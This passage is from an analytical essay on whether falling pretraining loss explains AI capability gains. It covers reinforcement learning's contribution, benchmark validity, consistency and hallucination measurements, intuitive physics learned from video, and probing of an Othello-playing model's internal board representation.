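To see what loss leaves out, we need a separate measure of what the finished models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan compared loss with this index. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had led the OpenAI team that published scaling laws in 2020. The scores below for four OpenAI models come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article. The summary labels them AECI, a variant of the index, so they may differ slightly from Epoch's figures.

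| Model | Loss of its base model | Typical probability of the right token | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 16.6 points a year in the period of reasoning models, so the gap equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier. According to OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, the company continued to scale up reinforcement learning while developing o3. GPT-4.5 predicts the code much better than o3 does but scores 12 points lower.

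The 22-point difference measures only what o3's additional training, and the longer reasoning it made possible, added to a base that predicted text no better. It doesn't mean that pretraining supplied the other 127 points, because GPT-4o had also gone through later training and the scale has no natural zero to count from. The tests in such an index also tend to have answers that a program can check, which suits reinforcement learning best, so the gain may be smaller on tasks without checkable answers.

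Better prediction seems to help when models get similar later training. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points above GPT-4o, and the main recorded difference is that GPT-4.5 has a larger base model with a lower loss. Pachocki also associates a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics. A better base model may give later training more to build on.

### Why capability scores didn't speed up with the loss

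The loss began to fall faster in early 2026, but Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's capability index shows a change in trend at that time. If loss were the main driver of ability, capability scores should have started rising faster then too. METR had expected such a change, since loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence.

Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible reason in a METR research note of 5 December 2026. Models may also differ in how well they use many output tokens, and improving that skill can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes. Both indices let models write as much as is useful before answering. The balance between good prediction and good use of long outputs has varied across OpenAI's models over time, so scores can rise steadily through fast progress in one and then in the other. METR presents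 this as a hypothesis, and it reviews research notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

A model can get better at solving problems without getting better at prediction. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. It reaches the right answer in $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of its attempts. If it learns to check its work and corrects half of its mistakes, it gets each step right 97.5% of the time and solves the problem in 60% of attempts. Its ability to predict the next token of someone else's code need not have changed. OpenAI likewise found that letting a model reason at length doesn't lower its loss, according to overfeed.news.

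The timing of earlier progress fits this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when developers were turning to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, apparently because of reasoning models.

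In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist writes that the score of OpenAI's best model began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Some people attribute Anthropic's speedup to coding agents that help with AI research, but nobody had proposed that explanation for OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist suggests that both speedups might have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which the two companies adopted at different times. The data are sparse, and both explanations could be partly true.

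### Anthropic's models and the open models

In a similar case from Anthropic's records, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased what models could do with almost no change in loss.

Each company measured loss on its own code, so the slopes are comparable but the losses themselves are not. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The long plateau therefore seems specific to OpenAI rather than a general limit on pretraining.

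Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit because it doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, and developers could shift it by changing the training mix or the format of the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, however capable it was. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

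Ivanov estimated how large the missing part usually is, which two companies' selected examples can't show. He studied 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts a finished model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. Of two models with equal base losses, the one released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. That is about 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved over the period, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%.

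Roughly half of open models' recent progress didn't depend on better prediction. The estimate leaves out the initial jump from ordinary models to reasoning models, because every model in the sample was already a reasoning model, so the share could be too low for the whole period since GPT-4. Ivanov also doubts whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Release date is a proxy for everything that improved over time, including better later training, longer reasoning and perhaps changes to base models that their loss doesn't capture.

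### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The records show that later training matters a great deal. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to do things it couldn't do before, or it might make the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. In the second case, most of the credit would still belong to pretraining.

The way the method works gives some support to the latter view. For a mathematical problem, the model writes many attempted solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. An attempt of 10,000 tokens may also earn only a mark of right or wrong, which is at most one bit of information, while pretraining compares the model's prediction with the actual text at each of 10,000 positions. The essay *AI in 2025* quotes an estimate that an hour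 of reinforcement learning gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information than an hour of training on worked examples. Such a signal seems unlikely to convey a large body of new knowledge.

Researchers test the question by sampling a base model many times on the same problem and counting the problem as solved if any answer is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

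$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts scores near zero on an ordinary test, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

Suppose a test has 100 problems. On each attempt, a base model has a 5% chance of solving any of 60 problems and no chance of solving the other 40. After reinforcement learning, the model has an 80% chance of solving any of 50 problems and no chance of solving the other 50. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 3 problems on average and the trained model solves 40. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves practically all of its 60, while the trained model solves only its 50. The training has made the model far more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

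In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared open base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning, using tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained versions did better when each model had one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. Most of the reasoning in the trained models' answers was also of a kind that the base models were already fairly likely to produce. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions did gain the ability to solve new problems.

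A base model can get an answer right by luck, especially with hundreds of attempts. In a competition where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution for most of them.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get the same gains without further training. A model normally picks each token according to its probability at that point. Their method instead favours answers that are probable as a whole, by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power. If one answer is three times as probable as another, the fourth power makes it 81 times as probable. There are too many possible answers to list, so the program repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and compares the probabilities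 of the old and new versions to decide whether to keep the change. On tests of mathematics, programming and science, base models came close to versions trained by reinforcement learning and sometimes beat them. The method needs much more compute per answer, but no labels or checker. This is the best evidence that unsupervised learning had already supplied the ability to solve these problems.

The evidence is weaker for long and difficult tasks. If a task takes 100 steps and a base model gets each right 90% of the time, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, and somebody still has to find the successful one. Calling that an ability would be odd, like saying that a machine typing at random can write proofs because it might eventually type one.

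Reinforcement learning can also build on its own results. Suppose a problem needs two skills, and a base model succeeds at each once in 100 attempts. It solves the combined problem once in 10,000 attempts, too rarely for the model to learn much from training on it. But training on easier problems might raise the success rate for each skill to 90%, and the model would then solve the combined problem 81% of the time. Pretraining supplied both skills in this example, but the ability to solve the combined problem reliably is new in practice.

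In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, on a wide range of tasks that included logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed at every attempt. The original was not a pure base model, since it had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, but the result shows that a base model's limits on one set of tests needn't be permanent. By 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned to play chess at a superhuman level from only the rules and the results of its own games. Reinforcement learning can therefore create abilities from very little. How often it does so in language models probably depends on how long developers train them and how varied the tasks are.

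The figures from 2026 don't settle the dispute. OpenAI could have produced the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 either by teaching its model new skills or by making its rare successes common. Pachocki's word "harnessing" fits the second possibility, while the gains that Ivanov found at a fixed loss fit either. Raschka (2026) proposes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. That seems about right for facts, but for long chains of reasoning it is much harder to distinguish gaining access to a skill from learning it.

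### What the forecast can claim from current abilities

The forecast was about learning from unlabelled data, so the strongest evidence for it comes from base models. GPT-2's answers about documents are evidence of this kind. Karan and Du's results are too, but some base models in such studies, including Qwen2.5-Math, had trained on mathematical text written by models that had already gone through later training. Human examples and checked answers can influence a base model this way even if nobody labels its data.

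Developers also choose pretraining data with later training in mind. In a June report on its model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) describes an intermediate stage that emphasises science, mathematics and programming to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. The company left synthetic text out of pretraining and tried to remove AI-written text from what it collected. It credits the two early stages with only some of what a finished model needs, namely broad predictive competence and knowledge.

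A high score from o3 or its successors is therefore only indirect evidence about unsupervised learners. All of these systems began with pretraining, and lower loss has generally made the finished model better. But the comparisons at equal loss show that prediction alone doesn't explain their progress, and we can't infer from a finished model how its base model would have performed on its own.

The forecast was more accurate about computing power than about unlabelled data. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power, and in mathematics and programming a program can check the answers, so people do not need to label each one. No such program exists for decisions about medical treatment or hiring. *AI in 2025* judged that, after two years of trying, it was still unclear whether training on tasks with checkable answers improves performance on tasks without them.

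## Tests of behaviour: what models get right and wrong

Test scores are the most direct evidence of whether a finished model comprehends anything, though they can't show which stage of training produced an ability. A right answer is stronger evidence of comprehension when a system without comprehension would be more likely to get the question wrong. Suppose a system that comprehends a subject answers 95% of exam questions correctly, and a system that has only stored old exams answers 90% correctly. A correct answer then multiplies the odds of comprehension by $0.95/0.90 \approx 1.06$. If the questions are new and have four choices, the second system has to guess and is right 25% of the time, so the factor rises to $0.95/0.25 = 3.8$.

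Memorisation is the best-known reason a right answer can mislead. Test questions end up on the web and then in training data. Developers also have an incentive to fit their models to well-known tests. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) compares this with coaching people for IQ tests, which raises their scores but makes the scores worse at predicting how they do on other tasks.

A model can also answer a new question by a shortcut. Psychologists use stories to test whether children understand that other people can hold false beliefs. In one story, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Keller and Eisenmann describe how Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original test but often failed the altered one, as if it were still answering the familiar version.

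Finally, a model may answer one version of a question correctly and another wrongly. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 models whose scores could change with the order of the answer choices. On questions about values, though, *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that people gave the same answer to a reworded question about 85% of the time, while eight of nine models always did.

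### From reading tests to Humanity's Last Exam

Tests of reading have repeatedly become too easy for models. Keller and Eisenmann recount that BERT, an early predecessor of today's models, brought scores on the question-answering test SQuAD and the language test GLUE close to 100% much sooner than expected. Researchers replaced these with harder tests, including CoQA, on which GPT-2 had scored 55, but newer models soon mastered those too. The MMLU exam stayed difficult a little longer. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on it in 2022, but models were scoring above 90% by the time *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) appeared in Nature.

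The Nature article describes the intended replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from expert-level questions in many subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with the help of tools, which may account for part of the gain.

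Some of the remaining errors are in the exam itself. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of its physics questions, most requiring several steps of reasoning, and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. If the other subjects had the same share of faulty answers, which nobody has shown, a perfect expert would score only about 84%. The exam's makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026).

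An article from the University of Sydney (2026) argues that inferring human-like intelligence from such scores is like concluding that a calculator understands mathematics because it solves equations quickly. The comparison is a fair warning about human likeness, but a calculator can do only the operations its designers built in and can't read a question about ancient languages. The exam is so broad that a single shortcut is unlikely to explain a score of 74%. Memorisation is harder to rule out because the exam had been in use for almost two years.

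### Theorems that nobody had proved before

In 2026, AI systems solved many open problems in mathematics. They could not have recalled the answers, because none existed yet. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids, and a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

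Individual successes don't show how often a model fails. The best evidence on that is a collection of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that three of them had a sign error. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Mathematicians had left these problems open, so the 9% isn't comparable to an exam score.

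Shortcuts are also a poor explanation for a long, correct proof. If a proof has 1,000 steps and a shortcut gets each step right 99% of the time, the whole proof will be right about once in 23,000 attempts. A program like Lean rejects the other attempts, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians meant, so a person still has to read that statement.

These results are the strongest evidence that models comprehend something in the behavioural sense, the half of the two-part definition that requires right answers in changed situations. An open problem is about as new a situation as a test can offer. But the evidence covers only mathematics, where reinforcement learning can use checkable answers, so it can't show what models would have learned from unlabelled text alone. It also doesn't show that the same models are reliable on easier questions.

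### Easy questions, asked many times

Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote questions that most people find easy. In one, the model looks at a picture and counts the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. Each of the 136 original questions has three variants, which change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but not the task. Eighteen models each answered all 544 questions six times, without tools.

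The researchers wanted to know how often a model would get all four versions right, four times each. If a model answers a question correctly in $c$ of its six attempts, the chance that four attempts drawn at random are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

For $c = 6$ this is 1, and for $c = 5$ it is 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four versions gives the chance that all 16 attempts are correct. One mistake in 24 attempts therefore reduces the score for that group of questions from 100% to 33%.

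The five most consistent models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but averaged 86% by the stricter measure used in the last three columns of the table.

| Model | Right on one try | All 16 attempts right | Mathematics and symbols | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
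| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Some drop is inevitable when all 16 attempts have to succeed. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly over the questions, it would have scored $0.978^{16}$, or about 70%. It scored 92.4% because it got a few questions wrong nearly every time and almost all the others right every time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes failed.

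A model that fails one version of a question usually still has the skill being tested. Among the 12 most consistent models, when a model made mistakes in a group of four versions, they were mostly confined to one version, and it solved the other three every time. Different models also tended to fail the same version. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant, although human reviewers had found nothing ambiguous in it. Something about a particular picture or wording can evidently make a model fail at a skill it shows elsewhere, which is partial comprehension under the two-part definition.

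About 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception errors, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Kelly's team used Claude Fable 5.2 to classify the errors, and a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, gave a share of 72%. Longer reasoning helped little with pictures. When the team reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and symbols but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. A model that writes out its reasoning can catch an arithmetic error, but if it has misread the picture, it may reason from the wrong facts.

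In 8% of the wrong attempts, the model answered a familiar question instead of the one asked, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. So Ullman's finding about GPT-3.5 still applies to some models released in 2026, though few attempts are now wrong and only a small share of those are wrong in this way.

These results don't show how often models fail at everyday questions, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one model on a panel of somewhat older ones had failed it. They also kept an original question only if at least three of four people had solved it. The average person still got only 90.8% of the originals right, and all four people solved 86 of the 136. The leading models therefore do better on one try than the average unaided person, though nobody tested how consistently one person would answer all the variants.

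### Definitions that models can't apply

Teachers infer a lot from a few exam answers. A student who correctly defines a haiku can probably recognise one, so the teacher needn't test them on every possible poem. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this inference works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

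"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls a set of questions a keystone if any person who misunderstands the concept would get at least one of them wrong. Models may misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, so they could answer every question correctly without understanding the concept. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Russian legend. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and afterwards recognised that it didn't.

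To measure how common this is, the team asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. They gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the team asked it to classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. The models failed 40% of the time when producing examples and 40% of the time when editing them. Their error rate for classification was about 28%, which the paper reports as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

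A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the study has no human baseline. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so passing a keystone made of one definition doesn't prove that a person understands. The post also criticises the scaling and halves all the published rates to undo it, although Mancoridis and colleagues had scaled only the classification rates in that table. Its author still guesses that people would fail less often than 20% to 30% of the time. But the missing baseline matters a good deal, since Kelly's volunteers made mistakes on almost a tenth of questions chosen for being easy.

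A second experiment tested whether models are consistent with themselves, which requires no comparison with people. The team asked nine models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether its text was an example. On a scale where 0 means full consistency and 1 means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so they contradicted their own answers about 30% of the time. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. Such inconsistency is hard to reconcile with comprehension, and reasoning seems to remove most of it. But despite its consistency, DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the other models at editing examples.

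All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current ones, but traces of the same failure remain. Kelly's team found 132 cases in which models made mistakes while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different answer. Nearly all of the 132 cases came from the smallest and fastest models.

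Exams designed for people are valid for models only if models fail where people fail, and the evidence on whether they do is conflicting. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people and models attempted 160 puzzles about finding the best explanation. People got 84.6% right on puzzles that at least three quarters of the models solved, and 48.7% on puzzles that at least three quarters of the models failed. The paper takes this as a sign that the models were reasoning, since puzzles they had memorised should have been easy for them even when people found them hard. It could also mean that some puzzles were badly worded and misled both people and models.

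Kelly and colleagues found the reverse. Across 19 kinds of easy question, models tended to do worst on the kinds where people did best, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, where models did badly. Both results may be correct, because the puzzles tested one kind of reasoning in text while Kelly's questions ranged from logic to pictures. A human exam may therefore test a model's verbal reasoning fairly but miss its failures of vision.

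### Who deceived whom, in twelve languages

Basic reading comprehension should be tested separately, because a model that misreads a request can't answer it well. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) tested it with sentences made of common words, such as "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary." They asked the models whether Mary deceived Lucy. She did, but because the second clause is passive, word order alone suggests that Lucy deceived Mary.

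Linguists adapted 40 such items from English into 11 other languages. In each language, 40 native speakers answered every item three times. GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 did the same in 40 separate runs each. Estimated accuracies for five of the languages show the range.

| Language | Native speakers | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
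| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

People were between 94% and 98% accurate in every language. Only GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian matched them. English has the most text, but no model did best in it, so the amount of text isn't all that matters. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that tokenizers may cut some languages into more useful pieces than others. A larger number of speakers helped more in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, perhaps because models need more text to learn them.

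The study also shows why consistency is not enough to establish comprehension. A set of three answers counted as stable if all three were right or all three were wrong, so a program that answered "yes" to everything would be perfectly stable. In Japanese, DeepSeek-V3 was more stable than native speakers, although its accuracy was about what guessing would give.

The models had to answer in a single word, so they could not write out their reasoning, which probably lowered their scores a lot. In Kelly's test, turning off reasoning in Gemini 3.6 Flash cut its consistency score from 44.7% to 8.0%. The single-word results show how models of 2024 and early 2025 read without reasoning first, and reasoning models of late 2026 would very likely do better. GPT-6.2 Astra still scored below 90% on the reasoning and language part of Kelly's test, but that part included pictures and had only 18 groups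 of questions.

### Expectations learned from video

Part of LeCun's 2017 forecast was that machines would learn how the world works by watching it. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, including LeCun, tested this in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). Their model, V-JEPA, had learned from ordinary videos with parts hidden. It predicted the vector, a list of numbers, that another part of the network would produce from the hidden footage. Because it didn't have to reconstruct the missing pixels, it could ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves.

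To find out what V-JEPA expected, the team borrowed a method from research on babies, who look longer at events that shouldn't happen. The researchers showed the model pairs of similar clips, one possible and one impossible. In an impossible clip, for instance, an object might pass behind a screen and no longer be there when the screen drops. From the first frames, V-JEPA predicted a vector $\hat{z}$ for the frames that followed, and the researchers compared it with the vector $z$ that the network computed from the actual frames. The distance between them,

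$$\text{surprise} = \lVert \hat{z} - z \rVert,$$

should be larger for the impossible clip. Guessing would pick out the impossible clip half the time. On a test called IntPhys, V-JEPA did so in about 98% of pairs.

V-JEPA scored above chance even after training on a single week of video. Nobody had labelled the clips or rewarded the model for physical reasoning, so its score is cleaner evidence for unsupervised learning than any score from a finished language model. But models that predicted pixels, and language models that could take in video, scored close to chance. Unlabelled video was therefore not enough by itself, and what the researchers trained the model to predict made much of the difference.

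The later *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) used more complex scenes, and most models did no better than chance, while people were almost always right. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, described a successor trained on over a million hours of video. After further training on less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video, the model could plan how robot arms should pick up and place objects in laboratories it had never seen. A model can evidently learn enough from video to act in a simple setting while still missing physically impossible events in a complicated one.

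### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

For someone making a decision, a wrong answer is often worse than none. Artificial Analysis measures how models behave when they don't know a fact, using a hallucination rate that counts wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, from November 2026, gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from late October, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

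The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One guesses on 59% of the other 40, so it gives about 84 answers, of which 28% are wrong. The other guesses on 4% of them and gives about 62 answers, of which fewer than 3% are wrong. A person who acts on every answer would be much safer with the second model, though an ordinary test would score both at 60%.

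Ordinary scoring also rewards guessing. A model that is 20% sure of an answer gains a fifth of a point on average by giving it, and nothing by saying it doesn't know. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 50% sure. Developers can choose such a rule, so a model that guesses often may still be able to recognise the limits of its knowledge.

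Models could also warn users by expressing doubt. In Kelly's test, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The team didn't record whether correct answers also expressed doubt, so a user can't tell from these figures whether a hesitant answer is more likely to be wrong.

### Melanie Mitchell's case for better tests

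Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who surveyed the debate about understanding with Krakauer, thinks researchers lack adequate methods for measuring what machines can do. In her keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, she notes that AI systems beat people on many tests of human-like abilities but fail in unhumanlike ways at real tasks that need the same abilities. She attributes this partly to the field's neglect of established experimental methods. Psychologists who study babies and animals can't assume that a subject solves a task the way an adult would, so they design experiments to rule out other explanations.

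One of Mitchell's examples in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. He tapped out answers with a hoof, but he was responding to small movements that his questioners made without noticing. He failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Testing him only with questioners who knew the answers would never have revealed his reliance on these cues. Mitchell and her co-authors make a related distinction in the title of a 2026 paper, *Distinguishing performance from competence in evaluations of humanlike abstract reasoning*.

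A low score on a test of beliefs can be as misleading as a high one, which gives defenders of machine comprehension a reply to evidence of failure. Keller and Eisenmann report that Pi and colleagues looked more closely at models' errors on Ullman's altered stories. Many errors disappeared when the story stated that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. The models had apparently missed a fact about transparency but could still reason about beliefs. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) proposes that reasoning before answering may also help, but notes that in some models the reasoning cannot be turned off for comparison.

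Others could reply that performance is enough, which is a good answer where someone can check each result. A proof that passes the proof checker Lean is correct whether or not its author works like a human mathematician. But the answer fails where people have to trust a model in cases they can't check, because they need to know whether its success will carry over to those cases.

ARC Prize, which makes tests of abstract reasoning, reads what models write as they play unfamiliar games. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how GPT-5.5 mistook an unknown game for the arcade game Breakout. Opus 4.7 completed one level by luck, which would count as a success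 in its score, and treated its false theory of the game as confirmed. Newer models have replaced both. Outsiders can't always repeat the exercise, because many companies show only summaries of their models' reasoning.

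## Inside the models: do they represent what the data are about?

Tests of behaviour don't measure the inner structure that comprehension also requires, but researchers with a copy of a neural network can look for it directly. As the network processes a token, each layer produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record and change any of them, but finding out what they represent is harder.

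### The Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the player flips the trapped discs to their own colour. Every move must trap at least one disc. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc. The disc on E6, for example, may have changed colour several times after it was placed.

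In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type model on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares and learned to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. After training, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because a model trained without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

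The researchers used a method called probing to test whether the model kept track of the board. They ran games through the model and recorded its activations after each move, along with what was on each square. They then trained a small separate classifier, the probe, to tell from the activations alone whether a square was empty, black or white, and tested it on examples it had not seen. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified 26% when trained on activations from an untrained network.

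The comparison with the untrained network matters because the moves determine the board. If the activations merely contained a copy of the moves, a powerful enough probe could work out the board itself, and its success would reflect the probe's ability rather than the model's. The untrained network's poor result makes this unlikely here. But probing alone finds only a correlation, because a fact can be readable from a model's activations without affecting its output. Similarly, a laptop's heat shows roughly how hard the processor is working, but the laptop's programs don't use the heat in their calculations.

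Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations to test whether the model's predictions would change to match. They chose one disc in a position, such as a white disc on E6, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified it as black. They made the same change in the later layers, which would otherwise have used some information from the original board. Once the model finished its calculation, they compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

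The edit changed the moves the model predicted, which would not have happened if the model made no use of the board it represented. Its predictions for the altered board contained an average of 2.68 mistakes without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. The method worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach, which can't have appeared in the training data.

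The simplest kind of probe, which only adds up the activations with fixed weights, was wrong about at least 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found the reason in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The model represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. Let one number be +1 if the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let another be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is the product of the two, with +1 for black and −1 for white, and a weighted sum can't match that product in all four cases.

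The simple probe classified about 99.6% of squares correctly when the team used the labels "mine" and "yours", compared with 75% when they used the colours. The team could then change a disc just by adding a fixed vector to the activations, which reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10. So when a probe finds nothing, the researchers may have tested for the wrong description of the world.

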